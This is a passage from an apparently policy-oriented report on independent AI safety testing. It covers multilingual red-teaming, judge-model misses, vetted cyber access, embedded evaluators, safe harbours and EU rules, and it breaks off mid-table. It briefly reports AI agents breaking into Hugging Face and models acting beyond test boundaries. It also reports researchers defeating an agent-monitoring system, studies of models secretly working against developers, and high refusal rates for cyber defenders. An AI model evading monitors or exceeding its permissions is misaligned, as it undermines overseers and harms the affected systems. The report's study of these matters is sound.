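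Answers like these make a safety score harder to interpret, since a model that doesn't understand a harmful request can't help much with it. The French institute found answers that counted as acceptable only because the model had misunderstood the prompt. A model could therefore look safe in Kiswahili because its Kiswahili is poor, and become more dangerous as its Kiswahili improves. Testers would have to measure ability as well as safety to notice this.

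Models also didn't always answer in the language of the prompt. One replied entirely in English to half of the Cantonese prompts. Such a reply may still be unsafe, but it reveals little about what the model would write in Cantonese.

Vij and colleagues call their results indicative, partly because they come from a single run in each language and from only a few human judges in most languages, with just one in Farsi.

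### Has the gap closed since?

Both models were already available when the institutes tested them in early 2025, so the results can't show how well today's frontier models handle Kiswahili or Korean.

In IMDA's second challenge, held in 2026, more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries tested whether apps built on AI models leak data (IMDA, *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*, 2026). A summary on the page for Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists "inadequate multilingual protections" among the main findings. In GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, Darshini Ramiah of IMDA warned that safeguards that work in English may fail unnoticed when people write in another language or script or use local slang.

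The gap therefore still existed in at least some products in 2026. But apps add their own instructions and filters to the model. If a developer wrote a filter only for English, the app could leak data in Thai even if the underlying model protected data equally well in both languages, so testing an app gives weaker evidence about a frontier model than testing the model directly.

The prompts from the joint test are public, so someone with API access could run them on a current model. The main drawback is that developers may have trained newer models on those prompts, which would make the models look safer than they are.

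### Can translators, emigrants and software fill the gap?

A provider might reasonably question the need for testers in Nairobi or Hanoi. It could instead translate its English tests, hire native speakers who live near its offices, and have another model judge the answers. This would be cheaper and faster than flying experts to Singapore.

*Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?* (2023) proposed using a model as the judge to deal with tight budgets, slow turnaround and a shortage of native speakers. It compared automatic judgments with over 20,000 human ones in eight languages and recommended caution.

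The joint test gives a more recent check. Japan's institute published full counts for 400 answers from each model.

| Japanese answers | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 400 | 400 |
| Unacceptable to the human judges | 81 | 30 |
| Also unacceptable to the automatic judge | 41 | 11 |
| Accepted by the automatic judge | 40 | 19 |

The automatic judge missed 59 of the 111 answers that the human judges found unacceptable, or 53%. A provider that relied on it would have thought that model 1 failed about 10% of the time, when the human figure was 20%. The automatic judge never flagged an acceptable answer, but a person would still have had to read the answers it passed to find the remaining failures. The human judges could see the automatic verdicts while they worked, which may have drawn them towards agreement. If so, the automatic judge's real error rate was higher.

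Across all the languages, disagreement most often arose when an answer opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. The software often rated such answers on the warning alone.

Vij and colleagues found that human and automatic judges disagreed more often in some languages than in others. The disagreement rate was 18.9% in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but no more than 5% in English, Cantonese, Kiswahili and Malay. A shortage of training data can't fully explain this, because much more text is available in Japanese than in Kiswahili. The rates probably also include disagreements over whether an answer was a refusal. In French, for example, the judges agreed 97% of the time on whether answers were acceptable, but disagreed 8.3% of the time overall.

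Native Farsi speakers outside Iran judged Farsi answers better than the automatic judge did. No Iranian institute took part in the joint test, so Canada's institute judged these answers. It found 21 cases in which the English answer was acceptable and the Farsi one was not, usually because of an unsafe detail in an otherwise safe answer. In one case, the model refused to reveal military secrets but ended by recommending that people send such information through messaging apps popular with Farsi speakers. The automatic judge missed details of this kind.

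This supports the provider's argument, since a tester doesn't have to live in Iran to find a model's flaws in Farsi. But the work in Canada used formal Farsi prompts, although people often chat informally, and the institute recommended adding speakers of Dari and Tajik, the related varieties spoken in Afghanistan and Tajikistan.

Canada's institute also judged the Cantonese answers, where its location mattered more. The prompts were in Hong Kong Cantonese, but the institute judged the answers by Canadian law and from the viewpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. As a result, some prompts no longer tested anything. For example, using a T.S. Eliot poem wasn't a violation because its copyright had expired in Canada. A judge in Hong Kong would have applied Hong Kong's law and would probably know more about its current slang and politics.

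Machine translation needed a lot of help as well. It kept confusing Cantonese with Mandarin, and a native speaker had to make extensive corrections.

Emigrants seem to be good substitutes for local testers when the work mainly requires fluency, but weaker ones when the answer depends on local law or recent events. Software is most useful after local experts have decided what to test. For example, *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025) introduced tests for toxic content in Singapore's less widely supported languages. Writing the tests required knowing which insults matter in Singapore, but a provider in California can now run them on every new model.

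### What keeps local testers away?

The testers in Singapore didn't need accounts with the model companies. The organisers reached agreements with the companies, and participants used the models through Humane Intelligence's website, with access the organisers had vetted beforehand. The multilingual test used open-weight models, so the institutes didn't need a provider's permission to take part. The two exercises show what local testers can find once they have access, but not how many would have failed a sign-up check.

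Most of the testers could probably have passed these checks. Eight of the nine countries in the 2024 challenge, all but China, were on OpenAI's list in June 2026, as was Kenya. The testers also tended to belong to institutions, and people who do rarely lack a phone number or a passport. University of Tokyo (2024) lists the Japanese team's members as coming from two universities, a national research institute, Japan's AI safety institute and an industry association.

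IMDA describes most AI testing today as centred on the West. Something other than account rules seems to be the main obstacle for testers in Thailand, Vietnam, Indonesia and China. Researchers in the first three countries can sign up with OpenAI, unlike those in China, so they should be doing much better if account rules were the main obstacle. IMDA doesn't distinguish between them and China, though it may have overlooked a difference.

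Money is a likely obstacle. IMDA found annotation the hardest part of the challenge, because it took significant resources to find people who knew each language and culture, train them and check their work. Suppose the researcher with 500 prompts translates them into Kiswahili and collects her usual 5,000 answers. If a Kenyan annotator needs two minutes for each answer, reading them all takes 167 hours. Having a second annotator check the first brings the total to 333 hours, or about $3,300 at $10 an hour. Zhang and colleagues put the API fees for repeating a typical paper at $50 to $500, so free access would remove only the smaller of her two costs.

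Large red-teaming exercises also need a sponsor. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) covers three of the largest public exercises that third parties have run on production models. All three had a government partner, which was the US government in two cases. A country whose government doesn't pay for such an exercise may never have one, regardless of the providers' rules.

Lack of training is a smaller obstacle. IMDA didn't expect its language and culture experts to know how to test a model, but after some workshops and a practice session, they each found about 30 biased answers in half a day.

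Membership of the network also matters. Kenya's institute was the only African one in the multilingual test, and no institute from South Asia, Latin America or the Middle East took part. The ten languages didn't include Spanish, Arabic, Hindi or Bengali. Account rules can't explain these gaps, because the models were open-weight. An Iranian laboratory could have downloaded them and run the same prompts, but it would not have been part of the group that chose the questions and interpreted the results.

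Account rules matter more when researchers want to test a closed model whose provider leaves their country off its list of supported countries. Ethiopia was on OpenAI's 2026 list but not on Anthropic's. A researcher in Addis Ababa could therefore test the safety of OpenAI's models in Amharic, but she would need help from someone abroad to test Claude. An Ethiopian emigrant in Nairobi might do this well if he had time.

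China is the clearest case. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence was a partner in the 2024 challenge. The organisers left out one of the four models, and the codenames make it impossible to tell whether it was Claude. If it wasn't, the Beijing team had access to Claude. Under Anthropic's current regional rules, IMDA would probably need an exception to include both Claude and the Beijing team in another challenge.

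## Vetted access for security and biology researchers

Vetted access gives wider permissions to users whose identity and purpose the provider has checked. Providers can decide who qualifies using the same information they mostly use to keep people out at sign-up.

Providers need such programmes because a defender's request, like a red-teamer's, can be identical to a criminal's. A security researcher who suspects a flaw in a hospital's software may ask a model for an exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw, to prove the flaw is real. If the model refuses, the hospital may never hear about it. Many cyber defenders were getting high refusal rates from frontier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

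Biology testers have a similar problem. To find out whether a model could help someone spread a disease, they have to ask it for that help. A refusal shows that the safeguard worked that time, but not how much the model could help someone who got past it.

### How OpenAI's programme grew

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 alongside its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, TestingCatalog reported. Applicants went through an automated identity check. In April, OpenAI added tiers for people willing to do more to show they were defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The highest tiers got a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. By June, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* listed three levels: ordinary GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 with adjusted safeguards, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for work such as authorised penetration testing.

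In August OpenAI reorganised these levels into two tiers of Daybreak, its set of security products. Daybreak Blue removes the filters that screen security requests to OpenAI's general models. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI has trained for security work and that refuse fewer requests.

The Red tier allows far more than the Blue tier. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of how often models respond to advanced requests, such as getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available through Red, completed 95.0%.

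Blue makes so little difference here because it removes only the filters around the model, and the model itself still refuses. The test is a little unfair to Blue because OpenAI intends it for more routine work, such as reviewing code and analysing malware. OpenAI also wrote the test, and a high completion rate doesn't show that the answers were good.

OpenAI was more cautious with GPT-6 Astra in September. It was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical", the top level on its scale of hacking ability, and only a small group of testers would get its most advanced security features, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The group included the US government and companies in the trusted access programme, but Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. OpenAI planned to open access more widely through Blue afterwards,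 and the table shows how far it had extended access by the end of November.

| Model | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
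| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

Almost three months after Astra's launch, most Blue users were still getting the same refusals from it as everyone else. OpenAI said it was working on this.

### What an applicant has to do

An individual applicant must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan, and turn on Advanced Account Security before starting the identity check. Advanced Account Security requires two secure ways to sign in, one of them a physical security key. OpenAI also considers the intended use, the risks, and how much the applicant could strengthen the wider security community. Approved applicants must still turn Daybreak on for their requests, because it is off by default.

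An applicant may buy a subscription and a key before finding out that she can't pass the identity check. Support staff can't override a refusal or explain the checks behind it.

Organisations follow a different route, in which an administrator submits a form, Persona checks the company, and OpenAI decides separately whether it qualifies for Blue and for Red. This route suits a university laboratory, whose members may have no other choice because Advanced Account Security isn't available for accounts that an enterprise manages or that belong to an email domain an organisation has claimed.

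The August announcement described both tiers as available to approved individuals and organisations. By the end of November, individuals couldn't apply for Red, although a few had been given access as an exception. A well-known researcher who works alone can therefore pass every check and still get only the other tier, which completed 2% of the advanced requests.

Daybreak isn't available in every region, and OpenAI's rules for it don't list the eligible countries, so being in a country on the ordinary API list may not be enough. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* reports that OpenAI promised poorer organisations $1 billion in subsidised access over six months, first in the United States and later in partner countries.

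Some applicants have failed verification for no obvious reason. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher at a large company wrote that Persona had accepted his identity but OpenAI had still turned him down. He said that Anthropic's equivalent programme, CVP, had verified him instantly. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, other users described losing access after they had been approved. OpenAI later blamed a technical issue in its verification process, apologised, and told the affected users to reapply, but did not guarantee that they would regain access.

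### Can a safety tester use it?

Daybreak is mainly for people who use a model to test software, not for people who test the model itself. Its rules allow defensive work on systems the user owns or has permission to examine. The researcher with 500 prompts could set up a practice server and measure how much GPT-6 Sol helps her break into it, but she would get no extra help with her prompts about fraud or biological weapons. She also doesn't want fewer refusals for most of her study, because she is measuring refusals.

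Red's specialised models would also be a poor guide to the public ones, because OpenAI has trained them differently. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at some kinds of exploit development but worse at a test of finding and reporting flaws. If she found that GPT-5.6-Cyber could do something dangerous, she would have to repeat the test on Sol before concluding anything about the model most people use.

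OpenAI also forbids Daybreak users to extend their access to third parties, so a researcher can't let a colleague in a region without Daybreak work through her account.

### Anthropic's chosen companies

Anthropic was more selective than OpenAI with its strongest security model. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Announces Restricted-Access Cybersecurity Model* reports that Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to 40 large technology companies in April under Project Glasswing, while OpenAI's programme had thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. Anthropic also limited Mythos 5 to selected partners, both before and after the June export order.

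This makes sense if the aim is to repair widely used software before criminals attack it. A company that makes an operating system can fix more flaws than a lone researcher. But it has little reason to study whether Mythos lies to its users, and even less reason to publish results that would embarrass a supplier it depends on.

Too little information is public to count either programme's members by country, and only some of OpenAI's participants are known. VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* names Bank of America, BlackRock, BNY, Citi and Cisco, among others. it-daily's *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners* adds Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which can build the models into their own security services. OpenAI's August announcement quotes the security firm SpecterOps. All ten companies have their headquarters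 in the United States except Accenture, which is based in Dublin.

These ten are not a fair sample. Large American companies are probably more willing to appear in an American company's announcement, and the thousands of individual members could live anywhere Daybreak is available. But showing that vetted access reaches much beyond America would require figures from the providers.

### What government testers can learn

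Government testers often get models with some safeguards removed for testing, which neither customers nor Daybreak users get. The best-documented example is the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) 2025 work on biological misuse, which covered ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. According to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*, OpenAI gave AISI prototypes, internal policy documents and non-public versions of its models with some protections lifted. AISI could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger. The two teams met weekly, and AISI sent more than a dozen vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded with changes to its policy enforcement, further training and engineering fixes.

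This access matters because it lets testers measure how much each safeguard contributes. Suppose a filter blocks 95% of harmful biology requests and the model refuses 90% of those that reach it. A tester with an ordinary account who sends 1,000 requests gets about five harmful answers, but she can't tell whether the filter or the model stopped most of the rest. AISI could turn off the filter and get about 100 harmful answers. It would then know that the system depends heavily on the filter, and that an attacker who found a way past it would get 20 times as many harmful answers.

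If AISI could also read the monitor's reasoning, it might find that the monitor missed a request because it misidentified a pathogen as a harmless related microbe. OpenAI could then correct that mistake instead of blocking every question about microbes. An ordinary tester would see only that the model answered the request.

CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, focused on security. It tested ChatGPT Agent before and after its release and found two new vulnerabilities that, under certain conditions, could have let an attacker impersonate a user. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. In April 2026 OpenAI gave CAISI and AISI GPT-5.4-Cyber to evaluate, according to SecurityBrief UK.

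OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes these agreements as voluntary, so a government has little recourse if a company changes its mind. AISI tested Astra before its release but reportedly not Mythos 5.1. The EU had an offer of access to Mythos in early June but began testing Mythos 5 only in September. Governments with less influence over American companies than the EU will probably find it harder to get access.

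Giving even trustworthy testers weaker safeguards also has risks. In August OpenAI (2026) disclosed incidents at two outside testing partners, where models had acted beyond the intended boundaries of security tests. Knowing who the testers were didn't prevent these incidents, so providers have good reason to check testers' equipment as well as their identity. However, few universities could afford a laboratory secure enough for the most capable models.

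### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised similar access. Embedded evaluators have roughly the same access as employees, so they can follow a model through training, question staff and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. AISI's biology testers could not necessarily do all of that, even with their special versions of the models.

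Six days later, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter with minimum conditions for evaluators' independence. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that they wanted evaluators that AI companies don't own or govern, that have no other significant business with those companies, and whose pay doesn't depend on their findings.

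Accenture seems to fail the test of having no other business with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the two companies already ran a joint business group. Anthropic is also paying for the work directly, although it says the money should eventually come from governments or a shared fund.

The agreement with METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates frontier models, looks much stronger. Since October, six METR employees have had Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems comparable to that of Anthropic's risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions of details such as customer data and parts of a model's design. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their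 executives. Critics, including David Sacks, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table compares their terms with those at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | Company | Subject | Size or length | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people | Its findings, without prior approval |
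| Accenture | Anthropic | Red teaming, alignment and safeguards | Investment planned over five years | No settled standard yet |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Six people, four months | Two reports, with possible redactions |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks | Nothing about internal-only models |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one type | One training run | Terms not given |
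| Goodfire | OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Terms not given | Some findings, though OpenAI's staff are the main readers |

OpenAI's evaluators can get unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring records, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That is far more access than any API customer gets, but less than an employee gets. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each team member and chooses which employees they can speak to. The blogger thezvi adds in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the evaluators can't read the company's internal messages and that none of the projects examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

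OpenAI acknowledged that METR's project is narrower than the one METR had proposed. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said he had seen outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised in public. OpenAI dismissed him and two colleagues in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that he and one of the others believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. The published terms support Balesni's main complaint, though he may be bitter about his dismissal. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees who saw them may now be less frank with evaluators.

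Apollo's contract lets OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish information from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal without disclosing the information, and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

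There is already some evidence that short visits are useful. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. METR reported in October that they had found several new vulnerabilities.

Evidence also suggests that a small team can cover little. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three outside researchers then had six days on site to investigate. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' reports often left out key details or were wrong. METR's team at Anthropic has more time, but Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants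 independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He compared them with the much larger teams of examiners stationed in big banks.

### Who should choose the examiners?

The best argument for small vetted groups is that a dangerous model is less likely to leak. Suppose each organisation with access has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. With 40 organisations, the chance of at least one leak is about 33%, and with 400 it is 98%. The real numbers are unknown, but the chance grows with the size of the group. If the single-source report that a China-linked group gained access to Mythos is right, even limiting access to 40 organisations does not guarantee secrecy.

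Vetting also makes users accountable. A provider can monitor a few hundred organisations more closely than millions of customers, and a named security firm has a reputation and a contract to lose. OpenAI says on its Japanese-language application page, *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, that it expects the checks to reduce the risk of misuse when combined with its other safeguards, but not to prevent all misuse.

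The main objection is that the company being evaluated picks its evaluators. Even a good evaluator may soften a criticism or avoid a sensitive subject, without being asked, if it needs the company's permission to return next year. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship in which evaluators have no uniform set of rules to rely on. The voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September calls for an independent outside auditor or evaluator but leaves the choice to the companies.

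A provider could argue that somebody has to choose the testers, and that it knows best who can handle its models safely. This is a reasonable argument for letting it reject a tester with poor security, but a much weaker one for letting it select the whole group, since the risk of leaks depends on how many people have access and how careful they are, not on who picked them. A public body could set the security requirements and choose 40 qualified testers without making the group larger. But a government can also show favouritism, as Britain found when it asked for an exemption from the June export order.

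The evaluators' narrow geographic range is harder to fix. Of those in the table, METR, Transluce and Goodfire are American, Apollo Research began in London, and Accenture is Irish and has an AI business, Faculty, that also began in London. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds SecureBio, an American biosecurity group, and early talks with Hugging Face, a company with French founders. None comes from Africa, Latin America or Asia. This matters because testers in Singapore found prejudices about caste and local ethnic groups that a team in San Francisco could easily have missed, and a team of six is unlikely to include readers of Hindi, Thai and Kiswahili.

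Such testers don't all need to work in Anthropic's offices. Someone checking a model for caste bias can do most of the work through an ordinary API account, and only tests of dangerous abilities or internal workings justify the tightest vetting. A provider could also reserve a few places for national institutes, starting with those that have already done joint tests, such as Kenya's. An evaluator from Nairobi would probably cost about as much as one from London, and Kenya's institute has already judged models' answers in Kiswahili.

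## Legal protection and free access for independent testers

An external evaluator working at Anthropic has permission to make Claude misbehave. The researcher with 500 prompts has only an ordinary account, and the usage policy forbids much of what she plans to do. If Anthropic closes her account, she can't finish the study or continue any other work that depends on Claude.

A safe harbour would give independent testers legal protection, and an EU code now calls for similar protection for some of them. Testers can also apply to OpenAI and Anthropic for free API credits.

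### How often do providers suspend researchers?

The best-known proposal is in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), a paper by Longpre, Kapoor and 21 colleagues. They knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image generator company Midjourney had suspended researchers during public interest research, with Midjourney doing so most often. They withheld most of the details to protect those researchers' anonymity, so readers can't tell how many suspensions there were or whether any were justified.

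The one case Longpre and colleagues describe is about copyright. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist, without warning or explanation, after he found what he called a "visual plagiarism problem" in its images. Suspensions like this cost users hundreds of dollars in unrefunded fees, and bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open another account. The case is weak evidence of how OpenAI or Anthropic would treat a red-teamer. Longpre and colleagues say OpenAI's enforcement was often lax.

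The fear of losing an account may do more damage than the suspensions. The team and its colleagues said they had an incentive to study milder attacks than they otherwise would, and that uncertainty about publishing could lead people to share results only with close contacts. These accounts could understate the problem, because they came from informal discussions among people who had chosen to do safety research and left out anyone the risk had already deterred.

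### Lawsuits and lost accounts

Longpre and colleagues ask companies for two promises. The first is a legal safe harbour, under which a company won't sue people who test in good faith. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who exceeds their authorised access to a computer. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against people who get around technical protections on copyrighted works. How these laws apply to a jailbreak isn't settled.

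The paper gives no example of an AI company suing a safety researcher. But OpenAI tried to get the *New York Times*' copyright lawsuit dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking, and that allegation might worry a university's lawyers.

The second promise is a technical safe harbour, under which the company won't penalise the tester's account. This is probably the more useful promise for most testers, because closing an account is much cheaper for a company than going to court. Without it, a company could keep its promise not to sue and still ban a tester after she published.

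Both promises apply only if the tester reports flaws promptly, keeps the details confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days), and leaves other people's data alone. The company also can't be the only judge of whether the tester acted in good faith, as Anthropic and Meta were under their policies at the time.

### Who decides that a tester is genuine?

Providers could let trusted universities, non-profits or government bodies vet researchers in advance. The provider would give these institutions API keys, and they would choose the researchers and answer for any misuse of the keys. The University of Michigan has already played a similar role in social media research, as the intermediary for independent access to Meta's user data.

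The alternative is to review a case after the provider flags an account. In the version that Longpre and colleagues sketch, the researcher first files a form with her name, institution, API key, timeline and the forbidden topics she intends to study. She might list fraud and weapons. If the provider's software then flagged her weapon prompts, staff could check that they matched the form. If someone used the account to ask how to break into a hospital's network, which the form doesn't cover, the provider could suspend her. She could then appeal, ideally to an impartial reviewer with a deadline of about 30 days.

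Having institutions vet researchers in advance would spread the work, but the paper acknowledges that a company could pick a handful of partners and leave out its critics. The paper suggests letting the National AI Research Resource, a US programme that shares computing resources with researchers, help choose the network. It also proposes that the list of acceptable institutions include major universities outside the United States and groups such as Masakhane, which works on African languages. Someone who works alone would still need an institution willing to take responsibility for her.

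### What companies have adopted

OpenAI read an early draft of the paper and extended its legal safe harbour to "academic model safety research", though the scope remained ambiguous. Anthropic and Meta protected only traditional security research, and Google had no safe harbour. Cohere, a Canadian developer, allowed adversarial testing if testers reported harmful outputs immediately, but it made no formal promise. A year later, Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

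Progress since then has been partial. Anthropic had no appeals process in early 2024 and now has one. It can also exempt its employees' close collaborators from its usage policy. This exemption is a technical safe harbour, but it depends on a connection to an employee, which is close to the favouritism that Longpre and colleagues complained about. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* tells researchers who think their work got them banned to appeal through the help centre. Neither company's rules for researchers mention an independent reviewer.

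In January, HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounty programmes, announced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that companies can adopt to authorise and legally protect people who test their AI systems. HackerOne already had a widely used version for traditional security research. According to CyberScoop, the new one builds on the US Justice Department's 2022 decision not to prosecute good-faith security research, and it also covers AI safety and unintended behaviour. The text protects testers only if the company has adopted it, so they should check the provider's own policy first.

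No company can guarantee that a tester won't be prosecuted. Generating some kinds of images is a crime in some countries whatever the purpose, and only a government can make an exception.

### The EU's terms for outside evaluators

On paper, the EU has gone further than any of these voluntary promises. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (October 2024) noted that the EU's AI Act required red teaming but set no minimum conditions for outsiders' access. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice partly filled this gap in July 2025. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act, but its safety chapter covers only providers of the most advanced models.

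The chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, requires signatories to give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to a model after its release. The evaluators get the most capable version on the market, its chains of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) and the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories don't have to give this access for a model that is no riskier than one they have already assessed.

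The provider must publish criteria for choosing among applicants. It can't train on the evaluators' prompts without permission or subject them to "legal or technical retaliation" for testing or publishing. Technical retaliation presumably includes closing an account, so the Code contains both promises that Longpre and colleagues wanted. A provider can normally delay publication for no more than 30 business days (about six weeks), less than half the usual 90 days.

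This access would suit the researcher well if a provider chose her, because she could send her weapon prompts to both the ordinary model and the version with few safeguards, and compare the answers. But the access is for studying systemic risks. The Code names four: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Providers have to look for others, but her fraud prompts might not qualify. The ban on retaliation appears to cover only evaluators a provider has accepted, so it probably wouldn't protect her if she ran the same study on an ordinary account.

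The Code also requires outside evaluations before release, unless the provider searches early and finds nobody qualified. A public call open for 20 business days is a sufficient search. Evaluators need secure systems, expertise in the risk and an agreement to protect confidential information. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says that outside evaluators often get little time and limited access and information. The paper adds that the Code calls for "appropriate access" without specifying what this means in practice. The phrase "an adequate number" of evaluators is just as vague, since a provider could argue that three are enough.

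### Who signed, and what can the Commission enforce?

By September 2026, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, listed 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, which is the one relevant to independent testers. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot were not on the list. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the EU AI Act if it applies to them, but they can show compliance in another way.

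The Act's rules for these models took effect in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them by requesting information, demanding access to a model or ordering a recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A rejected applicant cannot use these powers herself, and the Code's section on free access gives her no right of appeal, so she can only complain and hope that the Commission acts.

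An evaluator outside the EU can benefit on the same terms as one inside it, because the Code's definition of an independent external evaluator has no condition about nationality or residence. The Code defines one as a person or organisation that doesn't depend on the provider financially or in its management or operations, and that is free to reach its own conclusions. Conditions could still change, as the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) shows that its AI Office was still gathering advice in June on the independence and qualifications that evaluators should have.

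Outsiders have fewer opportunities when the EU does the testing itself. The article of the Act reproduced by Better Regulation allows the AI Office to evaluate a model and appoint independent experts to help, including some from its scientific panel. Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* reports that the panel has up to 60 members and that at least 80% must come from the EU and a few neighbouring countries. At most 12 members can therefore come from elsewhere.

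### Free credits

A tester who doesn't need a special version of the model can ask the provider to pay for her requests. OpenAI and Anthropic both run schemes for this, which offer similar amounts of money but have quite different rules.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | Up to $1,000, valid for a year | $1,000, occasionally more |
| Who can apply | People at universities, research organisations and non-profits that do research | Researchers working on AI safety and alignment |
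| Where | Countries on its API list | Countries where Claude is available |
| Applications reviewed | Every three months | First Monday of each month |
| Reply if unsuccessful | Email | None |
| Exemption from the usage policy | No | No |

With $1,000, the researcher could spend 20 cents on each of the 5,000 requests, which is probably plenty for short prompts. The $1,000 wouldn't pay the Kenyan annotators for a study in Kiswahili.

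The wait may be a bigger problem than the amount. If she applied to OpenAI on 1 October, it would review her application in December and send the credits four to six weeks after finishing that round, so she might start in late January. By then OpenAI may have replaced the model she wanted to test, so she would do better to pay for requests to a new model herself. Anthropic's monthly reviews are faster, but it sometimes gets thousands of applications in a week, and applicants who hear nothing after the review have to assume they were rejected.

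Neither scheme lists published papers as a requirement. On its application page, OpenAI encourages early-stage researchers to apply and says it is especially interested in people with limited money and institutional support. But it requires an affiliation, and researchers can't transfer their credits if they move to another university.

A newer OpenAI offer is less useful for a tester who needs the API, because it covers only the chat interface. *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* describes three free ChatGPT Plus seats for up to 12 months for approved faculty or postdoctoral researchers and their collaborators, with applications open on 23 November 2026.

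### Three testers

The table shows how these measures would apply to three people if the provider had adopted both parts of the safe harbour and Kenya were on the provider's list. The first works at a university in Beijing. The second is a self-taught tester in Nairobi who works alone and has no accepted papers. The third is a Russian citizen employed by a university in Berlin.

| | Beijing | Nairobi | Berlin |
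|---|---|---|---|
| Promise not to sue | Little use without an account | Helps | Helps |
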